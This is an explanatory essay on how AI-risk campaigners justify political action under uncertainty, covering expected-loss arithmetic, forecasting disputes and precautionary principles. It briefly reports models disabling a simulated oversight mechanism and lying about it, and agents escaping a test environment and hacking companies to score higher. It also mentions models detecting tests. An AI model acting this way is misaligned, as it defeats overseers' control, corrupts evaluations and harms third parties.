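# Urgency and Evidence in AI Risk Advocacy: How Movements Justify Political Action Before the Science Is Settled

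## What is uncertain, what is demanded, and who demands it

People who campaign on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want governments and companies to prevent severe harm from systems more capable than today's. Many fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have not established how likely such an outcome is. Campaigners often admit this but still want political action soon.

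In a flyer, PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, calls without qualification for governments to enforce a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The group is less certain about the danger and about whether a pause is possible. It names eminent scientists who have warned of extinction, but concedes that there is "not complete consensus" and gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a dissenter. To the objection that dangerous AI is a long way off, it replies, "Let's hope so - predicting the future is hard!" To the objection that a pause is impossible because China would never agree, it answers "Maybe" and adds, "We should still try."

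The argument linking the doubt to the demand is that so many experts have given warning that ignoring them would be reckless. PauseAI also writes that nobody can be sure AI will not surpass all humans very soon, treating uncertainty as a reason to act. A sceptic can answer that nobody can be sure it will, and much of the dispute over AI policy is about whether uncertainty favours one side more than the other.

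PauseAI's formal proposal (2024) goes further than the flyer. It would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they can guarantee the systems' safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end.

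In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written for the group in 2026, da Rui and Fournes give a practical reason for demanding a pause so bluntly. They describe the pause as an instrument and would back a better one if it appeared, but they argue that a movement cannot rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". On this view, a movement should include uncertainty in its reasoning but has to leave it out of its slogan.

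### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face the same conflict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks. The report does not recommend a policy.

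They trace the dilemma to two causes. The first is scientific, since developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do and nobody can yet explain its outputs with confidence. The second is that companies withhold much of what they know about training data and internal test results. Commercial competition and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and both would persist even if good evidence arrived. Waiting may close some of the scientific gaps, but it will not by itself make companies publish their test results. Some evidence has become harder to get, because models now regularly detect when someone is testing them.

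People who otherwise disagree often observe that AI develops faster than political institutions act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares those institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. When a UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the announcement described governments as already making consequential decisions under great uncertainty (UN, 2026).

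Politicians may sometimes hold back because they lack public support rather than evidence. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They conclude that what was missing was voters who care. If they are right, better science alone would not end the delay.

### Four uncertainties

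Campaign material tends to treat several unknowns as one. In a few sentences on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the lobbying group ControlAI claims that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, that it could lead to human extinction, and that a prohibition is needed. The passage raises at least four separate questions, which researchers have studied to very different degrees.

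The speed of capability growth is the best measured of the four uncertainties. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their evidence stops before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer half an hour. A year later, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Forecasts are much weaker than measurements of past growth, and the safety report's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration.

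Researchers have mostly used laboratory experiments to study whether very capable AI systems will act against their makers. In one experiment, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that such results could not show whether today's tendencies would grow into loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This incident outside the laboratory is stronger evidence about present-day agents than a staged experiment, but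 it is still indirect evidence about far more capable systems.

The least evidence is available on how bad the result would be. Some experts find extinction plausible; others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat modelling, the step-by-step study of how a disaster would unfold, among the missing research. The July break-in hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nevertheless worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He is extrapolating from one incident, so the weight of his claim depends on how far one trusts his view of the trend.

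There is some evidence on whether modest policies would help, but almost none on drastic ones. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term, and rules on transparency and incident reporting were too new to judge. No one has tried a worldwide pause on AI, and PauseAI itself warns that a badly executed pause can backfire.

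Separating these questions makes it easier to see where people disagree. Amodei shares PauseAI's fear of losing control of AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. They disagree mostly about policy. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still support a slowdown because of cyberattacks. A stated probability of doom usually combines speed, behaviour and severity into one number and leaves out whether any policy would lower it.

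### The parties

- PauseAI organises volunteers in more than 15 countries and wants a pause under a binding treaty. It had spent under $600,000 in its first three years, according to da Rui and Fournes, and is separate from PauseAI US.
- Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.
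- ControlAI seeks a prohibition on superintelligence, mainly by briefing legislators. ControlAI counts more than 125 UK lawmakers among its supporters.
- The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised the best-known open letters, in 2023 and 2025.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, spent many years on the theory of making superintelligence safe and now argues for an international halt.
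- The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk.
- Employees of AI companies have asked for more openness about risks and, since 2026, for the means to slow development down.
- Company chiefs, among them Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, call for slower progress or for limits while they continue to build.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are prominent sceptics. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, and prefer making society more resilient to restricting development.

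Sceptics and others do not divide over whether to accept the science. Narayanan served as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group. Contributors did not have to endorse every sentence, but people who want very different policies could evidently contribute to the same summary of the evidence.

### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The laboratories ignored it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*.
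- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety asked the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority. Its one-sentence text, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces, contains no specific policy.
- November 2023: the drafters of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) asked states to limit the computing power that developers may use for training, and to lower the limit as methods improve.
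- June 2024: current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to address risks more transparently, as SiliconANGLE (2025) recalled.
- October 2024: PauseAI, in the version of its proposal described above, asked for a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs.
- August 2025: Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to propose a treaty that bans large-scale training and restricts research.
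- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The letter drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.
- March 2026: PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute joined trade unions and religious groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which asks that humans stay in charge of AI.
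- July 2026: UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose remarks UN News (2026) carried, told governments "do not wait" to agree on shared rules.
- 28 July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
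- August 2026: WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU, asked for a temporary pause until companies prove to independent evaluators that dangerous systems are safe.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei asked companies and governments to slow the growth of capabilities. Elon Musk agreed publicly, and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.
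- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked Americans to leave work or school in support of a freeze, with partners that included National Nurses United.
- 21–22 November 2026: hundreds marched in London for a pause, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asked for legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. The same day Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.

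The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, regardless of what anyone learned in that time. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would last until a condition is met, so it would remain in place if nothing more were learned. The employees asked for less than either, only the ability to slow down, which a person can support without having decided that slowing down is right.

Company chiefs mostly ask for pacing, which would slow the development of more capable AI, rather than a pause, which would stop it for a time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, so extra time would now produce knowledge. This is a serious reply to the 2023 letter, but it covers only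 research, and legislators could have used those months too. The source of the argument also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief proposed new terms for that race, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

### Post-normal science

The problem is older than AI. In the early 1990s the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz coined the term "post-normal science" for cases in which facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They sorted problems by the uncertainty of the system and the stakes of the decision. When both are low, applied science is enough. When they are moderate, professionals such as surgeons or engineers also use their own judgement. When either is very high, Funtowicz and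 Ravetz argued, expert judgement is not enough, and the people who will live with the outcome should help assess the evidence. They called this wider group an "extended peer community".

AI fits the description in several respects, including disputed values. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in his view delay harms people. PauseAI holds that superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control, even if it is safe. Measuring AI capabilities would not settle that disagreement. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement accounts for it by requiring public support as well as scientific consensus.

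Post-normal science fits AI less well on stakes and urgency. Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind problems where people could broadly see that much was at stake and time was short, but were unsure what to do. With AI, people also dispute how much is at stake and how little time remains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to unfold over decades, which would leave time for ordinary regulation to adapt. Anyone who invokes post-normal science as a reason to hurry has already rejected their view of how fast AI will change the world.

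## How a disputed probability becomes a reason to act

Campaigners can make a case for acting now without first settling how fast AI will change the world. They can argue that even a small chance of a very large loss is worth reducing. They multiply the size of the loss by its probability to get an expected loss, then compare how much a policy would reduce that expected loss with what the policy would cost.

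The probability often comes from well-known individuals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites among its grounds the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's estimate of 10–25%. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These figures reached a wide public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic around a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic.

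Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) put the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99%, Elon Musk's at around 20%, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts LeCun's at under 0.01%. Some of these people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

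### The argument step by step

Suppose that AI will cause a loss L with probability p unless governments adopt a certain policy. The policy would cut that probability by a fraction r, and it would cost C, in the same units as L. It therefore prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, and it is worth adopting when

p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by rL gives a threshold, p* = C/(rL). The policy is worth its cost if and only if p is above p*, so people need to know only whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value.

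These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Let L be 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive. Suppose a delay in AI development cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, so r = 10%, but costs 3 million lives because new cures arrive later. The threshold is then 3 million divided by 800 million, or 0.375%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept the delay, because it would save 8 million lives in expectation. At a risk of 0.1%, it would save only 800,000 in expectation, fewer than the 3 million it costs, so someone with that estimate should refuse. The calculation treats an expected death as equal to a certain one and gives no weight to people not yet born.

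The best-known attempt to estimate p systematically is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They debated for months and could earn money by persuading others. The table applies their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 to the illustrative policy, with its loss of 3 million lives.

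| Estimate | Probability | Expected lives saved if r = 10% | Expected lives saved if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 2 million | 0.2 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 3.04 million | 0.3 million |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 8 million | 0.8 million |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 24 million | 2.4 million |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 96 million | 9.6 million |

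At r = 10%, the AI experts' median implies that the delay would prevent eight times as many deaths as it causes. At the superforecasters' median, it would prevent only slightly more deaths than it causes, and a small change in any assumption would reverse the result. Even among the AI experts, the most worried group, a quarter gave a probability of 0.25% or less, at which the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

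If the delay removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 3.75% and the AI experts' median no longer reaches it. A policy might also increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to less careful developers. In that case r is negative and no value of p can justify the policy. With p = 3% and r = −5%, the policy would add 12 million expected deaths to the 3 million from delayed cures, and a higher p would add more. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore disagree about a pause if they disagree about r.

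### Paying for safety and paying for delay

Economists have worked out fuller versions of the argument. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies commonly place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita. His calculation gives no weight to future generations.

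In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, although he concedes that few people think that amount was optimal.

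In his model, any spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than about 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1%, or if spending worked a fifth as well, the product would fall below 1. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

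These results show that the expected-loss argument can support large expenditure without unusual ethical premises, but they do not establish that spending would reduce risk as much as assumed. Jones varies ξ from 0 to 0.99 because nobody has measured it, and he assumes that spending never makes matters worse. He also assumes that developers will build advanced AI whatever happens, so his figures support safety programmes more directly than a pause.

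The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning of existential risk, uses similar arithmetic in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to argue for building superintelligence fairly soon. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and that a safe superintelligence might save many of them. He considers only the interests of people now alive. If they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If AI medicine could extend those 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

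That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas most campaigners ask for delay. Bostrom adds a model in which safety research gradually lowers the risk while people keep dying of ordinary causes. In this model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer when the initial risk is high, but shorter when safety research is so slow that waiting achieves little. He favours moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances.

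Bostrom's death toll shows how much the threshold depends on C. The 3 million deaths in the worked example amount to less than 18 days of deaths worldwide. If a one-year delay cost the lives of everyone who died in that year, C would be 62 million and the threshold would rise to almost 8%. That is an extreme assumption, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute cures. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for action. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, his baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

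### Forecasts since the tournament

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the illustrative delay would save 160 million expected lives at the higher estimate and under a million at the lower one.

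By 2025 some of the original tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Anyone who thought the danger was low because they expected slow progress has a reason to revise that estimate. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy showed no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of p to use in the formula.

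The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest large set of forecasts, which dates from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

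These percentages look similar to the AI experts' 2022 estimates, but they are for a less severe event. A catastrophe that only just qualified would kill about 800 million people, which raises the threshold for the illustrative delay from 0.375% to 3.75%. Only the rapid-progress forecast exceeds that. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the threshold would be 0.375% and both forecasts would exceed it. The choice therefore depends partly on how quickly AI is advancing. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous problems in mathematics, and the description "capable assistant" did not fit them well.

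The gap between the two scenarios also offers a rough clue to r. The experts' median falls from 10% with rapid progress to 2% with slow progress, a reduction of 80%, far more than the tenth in the worked example. But progress that is slow because AI is hard to improve differs from progress that governments hold back, since developers might evade the rules or save up computing power to advance quickly later. Slower progress would also delay more of the benefits, which would increase C.

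A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay about these probabilities pointed out that the p in the formula should be the risk if nobody adopts the policy, whereas forecasters usually estimate the risk given what they expect governments to do. If astronomers were certain that governments would deflect an approaching asteroid, they would put the chance of disaster near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Some of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. To that extent, their forecasts understate the risk of doing nothing.

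Other surveys define "catastrophe" even more broadly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if institutions carry on as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in damage could qualify as catastrophic. If L is one million deaths, a policy that causes 3 million deaths will always cause more than it prevents, however likely the catastrophe is.

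### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should leave these probabilities out of policy altogether. They do not object to forecasting as research or to companies using it privately. But they argue that a government needs to justify restrictions to the people harmed by them, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models, and a number alone gives those people no reason to accept the restrictions. A forecaster could support the number with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor find all three inadequate.

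An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these reveals whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but they consider extinction from AI much further from past experience than a war or a country leaving the euro.

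A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but such estimates do not address loss of control.

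That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' 75th-percentile forecast was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile forecast. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what an AI might want or do, but offered no quantitative models of the danger. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views, despite months of debate. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events would soon have shown such forecasts to be wrong.

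In other fields, a forecaster can point to a good track record instead of explaining a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show why this fails for rare events. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is clearly the better forecaster, since G overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

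The two forecasters would be hard to tell apart by their scores. Only about 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%, and on those the two forecasts differ by less than one percentage point, so the difference in average score is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. If ε is the lowest probability G will state, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. With ε = 0.01, that is around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

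These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score, still far more than the 172 in the tournament. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% when it is one in a million could have an excellent record on everything else.

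Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to err upwards.

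The wording of a question can matter more than all of this. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which college graduates put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a percentage. When the institute gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million. In the worked example, 2% gives 16 million expected lives saved, while 1 in 30 million gives 27. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, but the tournament had not tested experts for it.

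The blogger also describes the mistake of treating ignorance about an event as evidence that it has a substantial chance of happening. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano will not erupt within 50 years, and so put the chance of an eruption at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

### What the defenders reply

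Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament's journal article who later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers interpret differently. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

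She argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class, and that changes in them are informative. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters can also say in advance how a major AI-enabled cyberattack would change their estimate of extinction risk, and observers can note who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress.

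The Ukraine example shows that forecasting can work for an unusual event that is weeks away, when troops are already gathering at a border. It is weak evidence that anyone can tell a 3% risk of extinction this century from a 0.03% risk. Hickman herself considers the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates less important than identifying the events that might lead to catastrophe. Her reply is a good defence of forecasting in general, but a weaker defence of using someone's p(doom) in a cost-benefit calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years.

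Another reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government refuses to name one. If it rejects the illustrative delay because the danger is too remote, it acts as though p were below 0.375%, and if it accepts the delay, it acts as though p were higher. A related argument, which titotal reports, is that a rough guess at the population of Tanzania is more useful than "I don't know" because it at least rules out ten people and a trillion.

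This reply is right that inaction involves a judgement, but the judgement need not be about p alone. A government might reject the delay because it thinks r is close to zero or C is much larger than 3 million. It might also think that the evidence only narrows p to between 0.01% and 10%. The formula then cannot settle whether to adopt a policy whose threshold falls inside that range, so the government needs another rule.

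The range of estimates may not matter for low-cost policies. If a reporting rule also reduced the risk by a tenth but cost the equivalent of 10,000 lives instead of 3 million, its threshold would be 0.00125%, far below every estimate in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position through a different argument, recommending policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates. Their standard is stricter because they also want a policy to do good on balance if the risk turns out to be negligible.

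Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase existential risk is harder to defend. It is also a forecast about unprecedented events, with no reference class or tested theory to support it. A reader asked whether uncertainty weakened both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the numbers used to support the restriction. That is a view about the burden of proof, and it provides no evidence that restrictions would increase existential risk.

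### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some of the reasoning about AI with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring infinite happiness. In the formula, an infinite L makes p* zero, so any probability above zero justifies any finite cost. Similarly, if L includes everyone who might ever live if humanity avoids extinction, reducing existential risk outweighs almost everything else, however small the risk.

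The same trouble arises without infinities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a puzzle in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if the victim refuses. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can keep raising the number of deaths until the expected loss from refusing exceeds the money. Most people conclude that paying would be foolish, although philosophers disagree about which step in the reasoning is wrong.

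Someone who argues for action on the basis of tiny probabilities does resemble the victim of the mugging. If the risk is one in a billion, eliminating it would save only 8 of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation. L would have to be 30 quadrillion lives, nearly all of them in the distant future, to justify the illustrative delay at that level of risk.

The comparison fails at the probabilities that campaigners usually cite. If p = 10%, the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.375% to be worth 3 million lives. If p = 50%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's estimate, the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.075%. Neither calculation counts future generations or infinite rewards. People buy insurance and wear seat belts to guard against much smaller dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic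 policy implications, which is why they attack the methods behind the estimates.

A sceptic who rejects the illustrative delay only because a stated risk of 10% is unsupported must be very confident that the figure is wrong. If the sceptic thinks there is some chance that the 10% figure is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero, the sceptic's own p falls below 0.375% only if that chance is under 3.75%. This means being more than 96% sure that the figure is wrong. For a stated risk of 50%, the sceptic would have to be more than 99% sure. A less confident sceptic would have to argue that the delay would do too little good, or cause far more than 3 million deaths.

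## Precaution and the burden of proof

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on what to do in the meantime if they settle who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence. In a criminal court the prosecution has it, so jurors who cannot tell whether the defendant is guilty must acquit. The burden of proof can also decide what happens to a new AI system when tests of it are inconclusive, without anyone estimating the danger. If a regulator may block a system only after someone shows that it is dangerous, the developer can release it, whereas if the developer must first show that the system is safe, the developer has to wait.

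Campaigners who argue this way don't need the expected-loss formula. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, standard decision theory suits situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability. Philosophers discuss precautionary principles partly as rules for situations that don't meet these conditions.

### Weak and strong versions

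The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for delay but does not require any particular measure, and an opponent can still argue that the damage would be minor or that the measure costs too much.

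In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) considers this version a truism, though a useful one. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

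Strong versions of the precautionary principle require proof of safety. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should prevent such activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

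In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the law professor Noah Sachs defends a milder version of the strong principle. He would presume in favour of regulation once a threat is serious, but let the developer overcome that presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable. US drug companies already work under such a rule, since they must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a new medicine. US chemical law, when Sachs wrote, instead required the government to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Companies therefore had little reason to study their own products, and basic toxicity data were missing for most of them. Sachs's point about information applies well to AI, where companies withhold many of their test results, because a developer that needs a licence has a reason to produce evidence and hand it over.

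AI campaigners have used both versions.

| Demand | Version | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, 2023 | Weak | Nobody has to prove safety; the risk deserves priority despite the doubt |
| PauseAI's proposal, 2024 | Strong | Developers must guarantee that any system more powerful than GPT-4 is safe |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Strong | Scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe, and the public must support it |
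| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 2025 | Strong | Governments keep up a halt until they judge that the danger has passed |
| AI company employees' letter, July 2026 | Weak | Nobody has to prove safety; the government should prepare the means to slow down |
| WeMove Europe's petition, August 2026 | Strong | Companies must prove to independent evaluators that dangerous systems are safe |

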